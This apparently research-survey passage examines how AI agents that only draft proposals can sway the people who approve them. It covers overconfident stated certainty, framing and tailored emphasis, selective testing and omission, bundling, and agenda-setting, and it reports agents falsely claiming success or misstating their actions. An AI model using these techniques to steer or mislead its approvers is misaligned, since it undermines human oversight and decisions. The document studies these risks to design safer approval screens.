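| Free, after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones (weights of 0.82 and 0.53), but without feedback, accuracy made no difference. A weight of 0.93 would move the manager from $50,000 to about $78,000, and a weight of 0.60 would move her to $68,000, so the agent's tone alone would add about $10,000 to the budget. All of these weights are high, probably because participants knew the adviser had seen a better picture, so the differences between the weights are more informative than their size.

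Confidence also made people less likely to check. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Among people who never bought feedback, the confident adviser's weight was 0.83 and the unsure one's was 0.42. Confidence made no difference to the weight among buyers, but people who choose to check may differ in other ways from those who don't.

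People's ratings of an adviser did not reliably show how far they followed its advice. Participants who had no feedback rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible than participants with feedback did (3.54 versus 4.41), but they moved just as far toward the advice. A company that asks approvers how much they trust an agent could therefore wrongly conclude that they are being cautious.

### An approval with an 80% threshold

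An approver has to turn a degree of certainty into a yes or a no. Suppose that approving a correct proposal gains 1, approving a wrong one loses 4, and rejecting a proposal leaves things as they are, at 0. If p is the chance that the proposal is correct, approving it is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so the approver should approve only when she is more than 80% sure. More generally, if a wrong approval costs c times what a right one gains, the threshold is c / (1 + c). For the loss of 100 in the earlier example, it is about 99%.

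Now suppose an agent labels every proposal "95% certain" but is right 70% of the time. An approver who believes the label expects to gain 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75 per proposal, so she approves. In fact she loses an average of 0.5 per proposal (5 × 0.70 − 4). She weighed the gains and losses correctly, but the inflated figure led her to approve proposals she should have refused. If the agent had labelled the same proposals "70% certain", she would have refused them all, so the agent steered her through its stated confidence alone.

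The label can change her decision even if she doesn't fully believe it. If her own estimate is 60% and she gives the agent's figure the usual weight of 0.39, she reaches about 74% and still refuses. She would approve at a weight of about 0.57, and confident advisers received more than that in every one of Sah and colleagues' feedback conditions. Understating certainty also leads to worse decisions. If an agent is right 90% of the time but says 70%, the approver refuses proposals that would have gained her 0.5 each.

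### How well language models' stated certainty matches their accuracy

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They graded the models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among the four options and honestly said "25%" would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing.

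The best models therefore do well on short questions, but agents' proposals usually come from longer work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from charts and answering questions about them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second copy of the same model how likely each finished change was to be correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of solving open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and then to attempt them.

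| Task | Model | Average stated certainty | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 97% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Judging finished code changes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Judging finished code changes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Judging finished code changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
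| Resolving open mathematical problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The overconfidence is largest on the hardest tasks. It also varies between tasks for the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was among the best in *ConfidenceBench* but was overconfident by about 14 points on the charts. An approver cannot assume that an agent whose estimates are reliable for one kind of work will be as reliable for another.

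Selection partly explains the mathematical result. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list problems it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and such a list will tend to include problems on which the model overestimates its chances. A proposal-only agent selects in a similar way when it drafts the option it rates highest. Its estimates for the actions it proposes can therefore be too high, even if its estimates for all the actions it considered are right on average.

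Overconfident estimates can still be useful for ranking. In the mathematical study, a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use its estimates to decide where to start, but an approver who took them literally and applied an 80% threshold would be badly misled. The coding agents were worse at ranking, and their estimates for finished changes ranked a success above a failure only 51% to 58% of the time. Copies of the models that had seen only the task did slightly better, but not significantly. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change anchors the model that reviews it.

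One cause of overconfidence is that an agent receives clear signals about some kinds of failure and none about others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software. The software returned an error when a command was malformed, but not when it broke company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. A report of success may therefore mean only that the code ran. Training that rewards sounding right may be another cause.

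### What readers take from wording and length

Most proposals don't state a probability, so approvers judge the agent's certainty from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured as the probability it assigned internally to each answer. In their experiments, 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

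The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59% to 60% of the time, and they generally thought the models more accurate than they were. The explanations therefore left out much of the useful information in these probabilities. The models are old, but the experiments are mainly evidence about readers.

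The researchers then varied the explanations. Readers gave the highest estimates when an explanation began "I am sure", lower ones when it began "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest when it began "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long justification can therefore make a proposal seem more certain even if it makes no claim of certainty that an auditor could later check.

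Advice from AI also changes how sure people are of themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. In one experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4. Those who asked for it tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In another experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people saw AI advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in the AI and in their own planning.

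The researchers removed a key step from each AI plan. People who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step. Reading a proposal can make an approver feel that she has understood it, so that feeling is weak evidence that she has checked it. If she becomes more certain as her trust in the agent grows, she also has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

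### Trust learned from agreement

Approvers often never find out whether a proposal was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, studied how people come to trust advisers without such feedback. They propose that people rely on their own confidence instead. When people already feel sure, they trust an adviser more for agreeing with them and less for disagreeing. In experiments with simulated advisers, participants could learn this way who was accurate and well calibrated, as long as the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own.

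A small calculation shows why the method works. Suppose an approver is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions where she feels sure. An independent agent that is right with probability a agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

An agent that is right 90% of the time agrees with her on 82% of these questions, and one that is right 60% of the time agrees on 58%, so she can tell them apart after enough cases. On questions where she is right only 60% of the time, the same two agents agree with her on 58% and 52%, so agreement helps her much less in telling them apart. It makes sense for her to give more weight to agreement when she is sure.

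The method fails if the agent tends to make the same mistakes as the approver. Pescetelli and Yeung found predictable distortions in trust when advisers and participants shared errors in this way. In the example, the approver is wrong on 10% of the questions where she feels sure, so even a perfect agent would agree with her on only 90% of them. An agent that always repeats her view would agree on 100% and look better than the perfect agent, even though it is right only as often as she is.

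An agent can gain trust this way without flattering anyone on purpose. It may agree with the approver because it has read the approver's earlier messages, or because both rely on the same mistaken supplier quote. The doctors' AI described earlier repeated far more of their diagnoses when it could see them. The resulting trust can then affect decisions where the approver has no firm view. If an agent always agrees with a manager about cleaning and lighting, which she knows well, she may also accept its figure for the boiler, even though she doesn't know boilers well.

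### Displayed probabilities, hedges and track records

One remedy is to show how sure the agent is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults, each of whom saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People rated answers marked with high confidence, such as "85%", as only 0.15 points more accurate on a five-point scale than those marked with low confidence, such as "30%". The indicator's format had little effect on trust, and none once people learned whether the answer was correct. The researchers assigned confidence levels without regard to correctness, so the experiment doesn't show whether accurate indicators improve decisions.

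Interviews by the same team suggest a reason for the weak effect. Some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how much of the answer was accurate or how closely it followed its source. One assumed that a confident system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. If approvers read the number as she did, a display meant to guide their checking could lead them to skip it.

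*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured decisions directly. Its 192 participants got eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and saw uncertainty expressed in one of three formats or not at all.

| Uncertainty display | Effect compared with no display |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in one's own answer; no increase in agreement with the AI |
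| A score for each step of reasoning | Less confidence in one's own answer; less checking of outside sources |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | More agreement with the AI |

None of the formats reliably made people more accurate. The displays used the model's actual confidence estimates, which were often too high when the model was wrong, so part of the failure may be due to inaccurate estimates rather than how people read them.

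General warnings do even less to help people tell good proposals from bad ones. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's trust in the models but did not make them more confident about deciding when to rely on one. A warning on every proposal can lower approvals of both kinds. Hedges in the answer itself can be more selective, but their effect depends on phrasing. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

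The best evidence for hedging comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who used their data to simulate matching each explanation's wording to the model's internal probability. Readers became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

An approver may benefit more than those participants did, because she can refuse a proposal without knowing the right answer. Suppose the agent that is right 70% of the time makes 100 proposals, with the same gains and losses as before. If she approves them all, she loses 50. If she knows only the overall rate, she refuses them all and ends at 0. If the agent can truthfully label half of them "90%" and the other half "50%", she approves only the first half and gains 50 × (5 × 0.9 − 4) = 25. None of the display experiments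 tested this kind of decision, so the fact that they did not improve accuracy does not show that calibrated labels are useless for approval.

Such labels need both good calibration and good ranking, and calibration is easier to fix. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction removed nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error. The correction could not improve the model's weak ranking, so an approver would mostly see estimates near 35% and would refuse nearly everything. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad changes. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad changes, but the differences were not statistically significant.

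Showing the agent's track record has better support, since free feedback led people to judge advisers by their accuracy in Sah and colleagues' experiments. Reviewers should see the record without having to look for it, because people were least likely to pay for feedback when the adviser sounded sure. Next to each new estimate, a prompt could show how often the agent's past "95%" proposals of the same kind were right.

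A record of 20 proposals would usually show that the agent in the example is overconfident. An agent that is right 95% of the time would make four or more errors in less than 2% of such records, while one that is right 70% of the time would do so in about 89% of them. Higher confidence levels are much harder to check. Over 100 proposals, an agent that is right 99.5% of the time makes half an error on average and one that is right 98% of the time makes two, so the record can't reliably distinguish them. Someone also has to establish which proposals were right. Code failures may show up within hours, but nobody learns how a rejected proposal would have turned out.

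## How the proposal is described and explained

An agent has to describe what it proposes, and its choice of wording, facts and reasons can change the approver's decision even if every statement is true. A deceptive agent might also give false explanations.

### Gains and losses

Suppose a server fails and puts 600 customer records at risk. The standard recovery, which runs unless someone intervenes, will save exactly 200 of them. An agent proposes a different repair, with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Both options save 200 records on average. An approver who reads that the standard recovery will save 200 records will probably reject the agent's gamble. If she reads that the standard recovery will lose 400, she is much more likely to approve the gamble.

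In psychology, a framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described in different words. One example is the problem about a deadly disease in Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 72% of people chose the sure option when the wording was about lives saved, while 78% chose the gamble when it was about deaths.

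The effect has replicated well. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a standardised difference of about 0.6 both in a project that repeated the experiment in many laboratories and in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. An effect that size is equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%.

The usual wording mentions only the survivors in one version and only the deaths in the other, so it changes two things at once. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, separated them in an experiment with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The descriptions mentioned the good side of each option, the bad side or both.

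| What the description mentions | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording: one side of the sure option, both sides of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Good side of the sure option, bad side of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Bad side of the sure option, good side of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |

Stating both sides of both options cut the gap between gain and loss wording from 23.7 points to about 10. Earlier, smaller studies had typically found that it removed the gap. Which sides the description mentioned mattered even more than the gain or loss wording. With gain wording throughout, the share of people who chose the gamble ranged from 11.3% to 62.0%, depending only on which sides were mentioned. An approval screen should therefore state both sides of the proposal and of the status quo.

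These choices were between options of equal average value, and people had little other information. More information might weaken the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students who opened at most one information card before choosing showed a 19-point gap, and those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students decided how many cards to open, so the careful ones may have been less susceptible to begin with.

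Framing also has much less effect on some other messages. Kühberger finds little evidence that stressing the benefits of acting works differently from stressing the costs of not acting. "Approve this budget to prevent breakdowns" may therefore work about as well as "Reject this budget and risk breakdowns".

The evidence on descriptions of the AI itself is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a simulated AI. On the samples where the AI was wrong, students made errors 13% of the time if they had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read nothing about its accuracy. The difference between the two equivalent wordings was not statistically significant. Knowing an agent's error rate is evidently not enough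 to spot its errors, since the group given no information followed the wrong advice most often but later gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI had been wrong.

### Framing effects on the agent

The agent reads descriptions too, and their wording can affect what it proposes. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal rights. Each scenario stated a probability either as a gain, such as a 60% chance of success, or as the equivalent loss, such as a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

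Changing the wording altered the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Of these changes, 98% were to or from "uncertain" rather than between yes and no. Most often, a model that was uncertain under the gain wording advised against the action under the loss wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 23% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 63%.

A supplier's wording could therefore affect whether an agent proposes a purchase, and the approver would see only the result. Having the agent read more may not help. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, most of the models still showed a gap between gain and loss framings after opening several information cards. Rewriting the probabilities in one standard format worked better, reducing the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7% in a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues.

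### Emphasis and tone

An agent can also stress whatever matters most to the reader while keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tailored the emphasis of its arguments to their demographic profile and values. Its recommendation, evidence and order of argument did not change.

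The tailored emphasis raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved rankings toward the AI's. Adapting the AI's style of speech to the person's personality had no reliable effect. Only the presentation of the advice differed, so the comparison isolates its steering effect. People noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by it, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. As with stated confidence, approvers' ratings of the agent would not reveal the steering.

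The stocks had no correct ranking, so the experiment cannot show whether tailoring leads to worse decisions. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes an experiment that could. Its AI always argued for the answer the participant had not chosen, so it was wrong whenever the participant was right. Presenting the AI as socially intelligent made participants follow it more often, but didn't make them better at telling when it was right. They abandoned 32.3% of their right answers, up from 24.2%, and corrected 39.4% of their wrong ones, up from 26.3%. About 64% of first answers were right, so the presentation added about 5 errors and 5 corrections per 100 decisions.

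Phrasing an AI's output as an observation instead of an instruction can reduce its influence on people's decisions. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a crisis line and asked whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers had trained one AI to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. People who decided without AI showed no such bias. When the biased AI's output was phrased as an instruction, people became more likely to send the police to these men, and clinicians were about as susceptible as everyone else. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

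The flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased AI. Its recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.7, while its flag multiplied them by 1.6. Among the other participants, the flag had no significant effect. A flag is therefore a good choice when the reader's judgment is at least as good as the AI's. A proposal-only agent can't fully use this remedy, because a drafted action with an approve button is already a recommendation. But it can still show what it found before it shows what it proposes to do.

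### What the agent leaves out

A description can be true and still omit what would change the decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much the choice of information can influence a decision, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate before a judge decides whether to convict. The same reasoning applies to an agent that chooses what information to give the person approving its proposal.

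Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 changes, of which 30 are good and 70 are bad. The approver cannot tell them apart on her own. She gains 1 for approving a good change, loses 1 for approving a bad one and gets 0 for rejecting one, so she approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be good. Training rewarded the agent for getting changes approved, and the agent chooses which tests to run. The approver knows how strict the tests are and sees every result.

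1. If the agent runs no tests, each change is 30% likely to be good, and she rejects all 100.
2. If it runs tests that only good changes pass, she approves 30 changes, all of them good.
3. Now suppose it runs easier tests, which all the good changes pass and so does a share x of the bad ones. The number that pass is 30 + 70x, and the chance that a passing change is good is 30 / (30 + 70x).
4. She approves the passing changes if this chance is at least 1/2, which means that 30 + 70x can be at most 60. The largest possible x is 3/7.
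5. At x = 3/7, 30 bad changes pass along with the 30 good ones. She approves 60 changes, half of them bad, and rejects the 40 that fail.

The agent has doubled its approvals by making the tests less informative. It cannot get more than 60 changes approved, because at least half of those the human approves must be good and there are only 30 good ones.

Each report that a change passed its tests is true, and the approver interprets it correctly. But with the tests the agent chose, she gains 30 − 30 = 0, the same as if she had rejected everything, so the information is worth nothing to her. The strict tests would have given her 30.

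She can recover most of it by committing to a stricter standard. If she refuses every change that is less than 80% likely to be good, the agent can get at most 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 approvals per 100, of which 7.5 are bad, and she gains 22.5. This works only if she keeps to the standard and if the agent, or the company that trains it, responds with stricter tests. If the tests stay as they were, she rejects everything and gains nothing.

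The 60% figure depends on the assumption that the agent is committed to its reporting rule, meaning that it fixes the tests in advance and cannot hide or alter a result afterwards. Without that commitment, the agent could write "passed" on every change. The word would then carry no information, and the approver would go back to rejecting all 100.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice without commitment in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed adviser can send any message without penalty, and the person who decides cannot check it. The messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned.

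In the maintenance budget example, suppose the right figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the agent knows it. The manager wants the right figure, and the agent wants one $10,000 higher. Each is worse off in proportion to the square of the gap between the approved budget and the figure they want. If the manager believed the agent's exact figures, the agent would do best to overstate them, so she cannot take them literally.

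A rougher report can be believable. If the agent reports "low" when the right figure is below 30 and "high" when it is above, her best budgets are the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 65. When the right figure is exactly 30, the agent favours 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by switching reports. It does better with "low" below 30 and with "high" above 30. With a slant of 10, the agent can convey at most two levels. With a slant of 25 or more, no report is believable, and she should set the budget at 50 whatever the agent writes.

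An AI agent can resemble either kind of adviser. If software always runs the same tests and displays every result, the agent is committed to a fixed way of reporting. A summary that the agent writes freely for each proposal is closer to Crawford and Sobel's unverifiable messages, although the approver may learn the agent's habits if it reports the same way thousands of times.

Both models assume that the approver draws the right conclusion from what the agent has left out. DeKay's participants did not do this reliably. They could have worked out the missing half of each description by subtraction, but their choices depended heavily on which half they saw. If the approver took "passed" at face value, an agent could get all 100 changes approved by choosing tests that every change passes.

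### Four approval screens

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists six ways in which approval prompts vary across existing products, including how much information they give about the action. Some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the user attach comments or changes. The best evidence on what an approval screen should contain comes from the November 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues, discussed earlier.

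The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on proposals about email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some of the harmful proposals were recognisable from the action itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Others, like the email in the invoice case, were harmful only because of earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
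- The second screen added the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in order of time.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It put one sentence above the buttons, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, and linked it to the steps that supported it.

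The last screen did not label anything a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the consequence with the instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
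| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Of that drop, 22.5 points came with the additional facts and 8.3 with the reorganisation, though the second part is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two richest screens was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory. The finding that the linked screen was about five seconds faster than the log is better supported, though the interval runs from almost no difference to 11 seconds.

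The linked screen did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe proposals with each of the two richest screens. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain. These groups are small, so the result is mainly useful as a guide for further research.

The two most detailed screens also took about twice as long as the conventional prompt and felt much more demanding, and people rejected more good proposals. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the first screen with the last would then prevent 0.31 harmful approvals per 100 proposals, but people would reject 5.8 more good proposals. Before counting the reviewer's time, that is worthwhile if the harm from a bad approval is more than about 19 times the benefit of a good one. The full screen would suit an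 agent that sends files outside the company better than one that renames them. But half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful, and people who rarely see a harmful one may read less carefully.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Besides describing an action, an agent usually explains why it proposes it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, although in principle an explanation should help them tell the difference. In the maze tasks that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch.

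An explanation can help an approver catch errors by making checks quicker, but it can also lead her to skip checks by making them seem unnecessary. Suppose a wrong approval leads to four hours of repair work and she thinks a proposal is 10% likely to be wrong. A check that reliably catches errors is then worth up to 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes of her time. If reading the log takes 30 minutes, she sensibly skips it. An explanation that points to the decisive step and cuts the check to 10 minutes makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also convinces her that an error is only 2% likely, the check seems worth less than 5 minutes, and she skips it again.

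Later research is consistent with this. Vicente and Matute describe the findings on explanations as mixed and cite a recent meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, described earlier, suggests that sources can be dangerous when they seem to support a wrong answer.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of a whole task. Their agent uses a web browser to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. It leaves a long trail of steps, summaries and screenshots. In a first study, 12 employees of a technology company found this trail tiresome to read and missed small errors that changed the result. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium question ended with a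 wrong answer.

The researchers next tried three kinds of summary with 12 other people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result, since the agent can search the right website and still misread the price. But people felt lost when a summary left the process out.

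The final study combined these ideas in a new screen that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the relevant step and screenshot. Another 12 people each judged eight finished answers, half with the new screen and half with the old one.

| Measure | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
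| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48, which is not meaningful. People caught errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right. The study was small, and the speed-up could be due to chance. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have evened out the accuracy of the two screens. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

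In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy best on the screen with linked consequences. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but it may be important that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took their summary from the agent's own reasoning, while Hossain and colleagues' screen relied on an independent record.

### Who writes what the approver reads

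The screen listing requirements and assumptions showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. The ticks looked like the results of an inspection but only repeated the agent's claims. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

The same problem occurred in their first study without any ticks. A participant asked the agent to add two side dishes to a pizza order. According to the agent's log, which was detailed and easy to read, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two.

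Hossain and colleagues' screen takes its facts from a separate recorder that never uses the agent's account. The recorder captures each command the agent issues, with its exact details and effects. A second component tracks where files come from, so a report built from raw invoice rows stays linked to those rows after the agent renames or copies it. The screen shows the user's restrictions in the user's own words. If an agent had followed the planted instructions in the vendor's note, it could truthfully describe the attachment as "the report for the auditor", but it could not remove the data's origin from the screen.

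A separate record limits selective disclosure the same way fixed tests do. In the example with 100 code changes, the agent got 30 bad changes approved because it chose the tests. If the company chooses the tests and the facts on the screen before any proposal exists, the agent can affect the description only by acting differently.

In the experiment with volunteers, the researchers made sure that the statements about consequences were correct. When they tested the monitoring software by itself, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. Its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64% when the record was incomplete. An approver who relies on the statement is unlikely to notice a violation that the software missed. Hossain and colleagues therefore show missing evidence as missing instead of treating it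 as a sign of safety.

A record of actions also shows little about what the agent failed to do. It can list the websites the agent opened, but someone still has to notice that the official price list is not among them. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, each of the 12 participants thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

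A record can show the manager that the agent read three quotes and drafted a budget of $80,000, but not why the agent chose the most expensive boiler. The agent has to explain that itself, so the screen should keep its reasons separate from the recorded facts and label them as the agent's own. The recorded facts should come first, because a plausible reason makes checking seem less necessary.

Even when a statement is built from a trustworthy record, the approver has to trust whoever designed the statement. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. They propose an experiment that includes some deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, to see whether reviewers open the linked evidence and catch the mistakes.

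## Which options the agent puts forward

An approval screen can describe a proposal accurately and in full, but it covers only what the agent chose to draft. If an approver can only accept or reject, choosing what to draft gives the agent a great deal of power, even over someone who understands the proposal perfectly and is not swayed by the agent's arguments.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied referendums on local public spending. The standard theory predicted that majority voting would produce the budget the middle voter wanted, because rival candidates would compete to offer it. In many places, however, a single body drafts the budget and residents can only vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal call this body the agenda setter and assume it wants the largest budget it can get. Its motives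 need not be selfish, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe the schools need the money. If voters reject the proposal, the law sets a fallback budget, such as last year's spending or nothing at all.

The model applies to the manager's maintenance budget if she is treated as the only voter. She wants to spend $50,000 and judges a budget only by how far it is from that figure. If she rejects the draft, spending stays at $20,000, which is $30,000 too low. She therefore prefers any draft between $20,000 and $80,000 to the status quo. An agent that favours spending and knows this can draft a budget just under $80,000, and she will sign it.

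A budget of 80 is about 18 more than the 62 that ordinary advice would produce, and the agent gets it even though she still thinks 50 is right. Her veto ensures that she does no worse than the status quo, but the agent decides how much she gains by approving. A draft of 50 would have cut her loss from 30 to 0, while a draft just under 80 leaves it at almost 30.

The two effects can also combine. At the usual weight of 0.39, a draft of 100 would raise the figure she thinks is right to about 70. That is closer to the draft (30 away) than to the status quo (50 away), so she would approve 100 as well. This presumably has a limit, because people give less weight to advice very far from their own view.

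A coding agent can get the same advantage by putting several changes into one proposal. Suppose a security fix is worth 10 to the approver and an unneeded redesign is worth −6. Together they are worth 4, so she approves both. If she could decide on each separately, she would accept the fix and refuse the redesign.

### Why a worse status quo gives the agent more power

If the status quo is q and q is below 50, the highest budget the manager will accept is as far above 50 as q is below it:

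50 + (50 − q) = 100 − q.

| Status quo | Highest budget she accepts | Excess over the 50 she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

Raising the status quo from 20 to 45 cuts the excess from 30 to 5, although neither the agent's nor the manager's preferences change.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending the voters will approve for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one they all consider too expensive.

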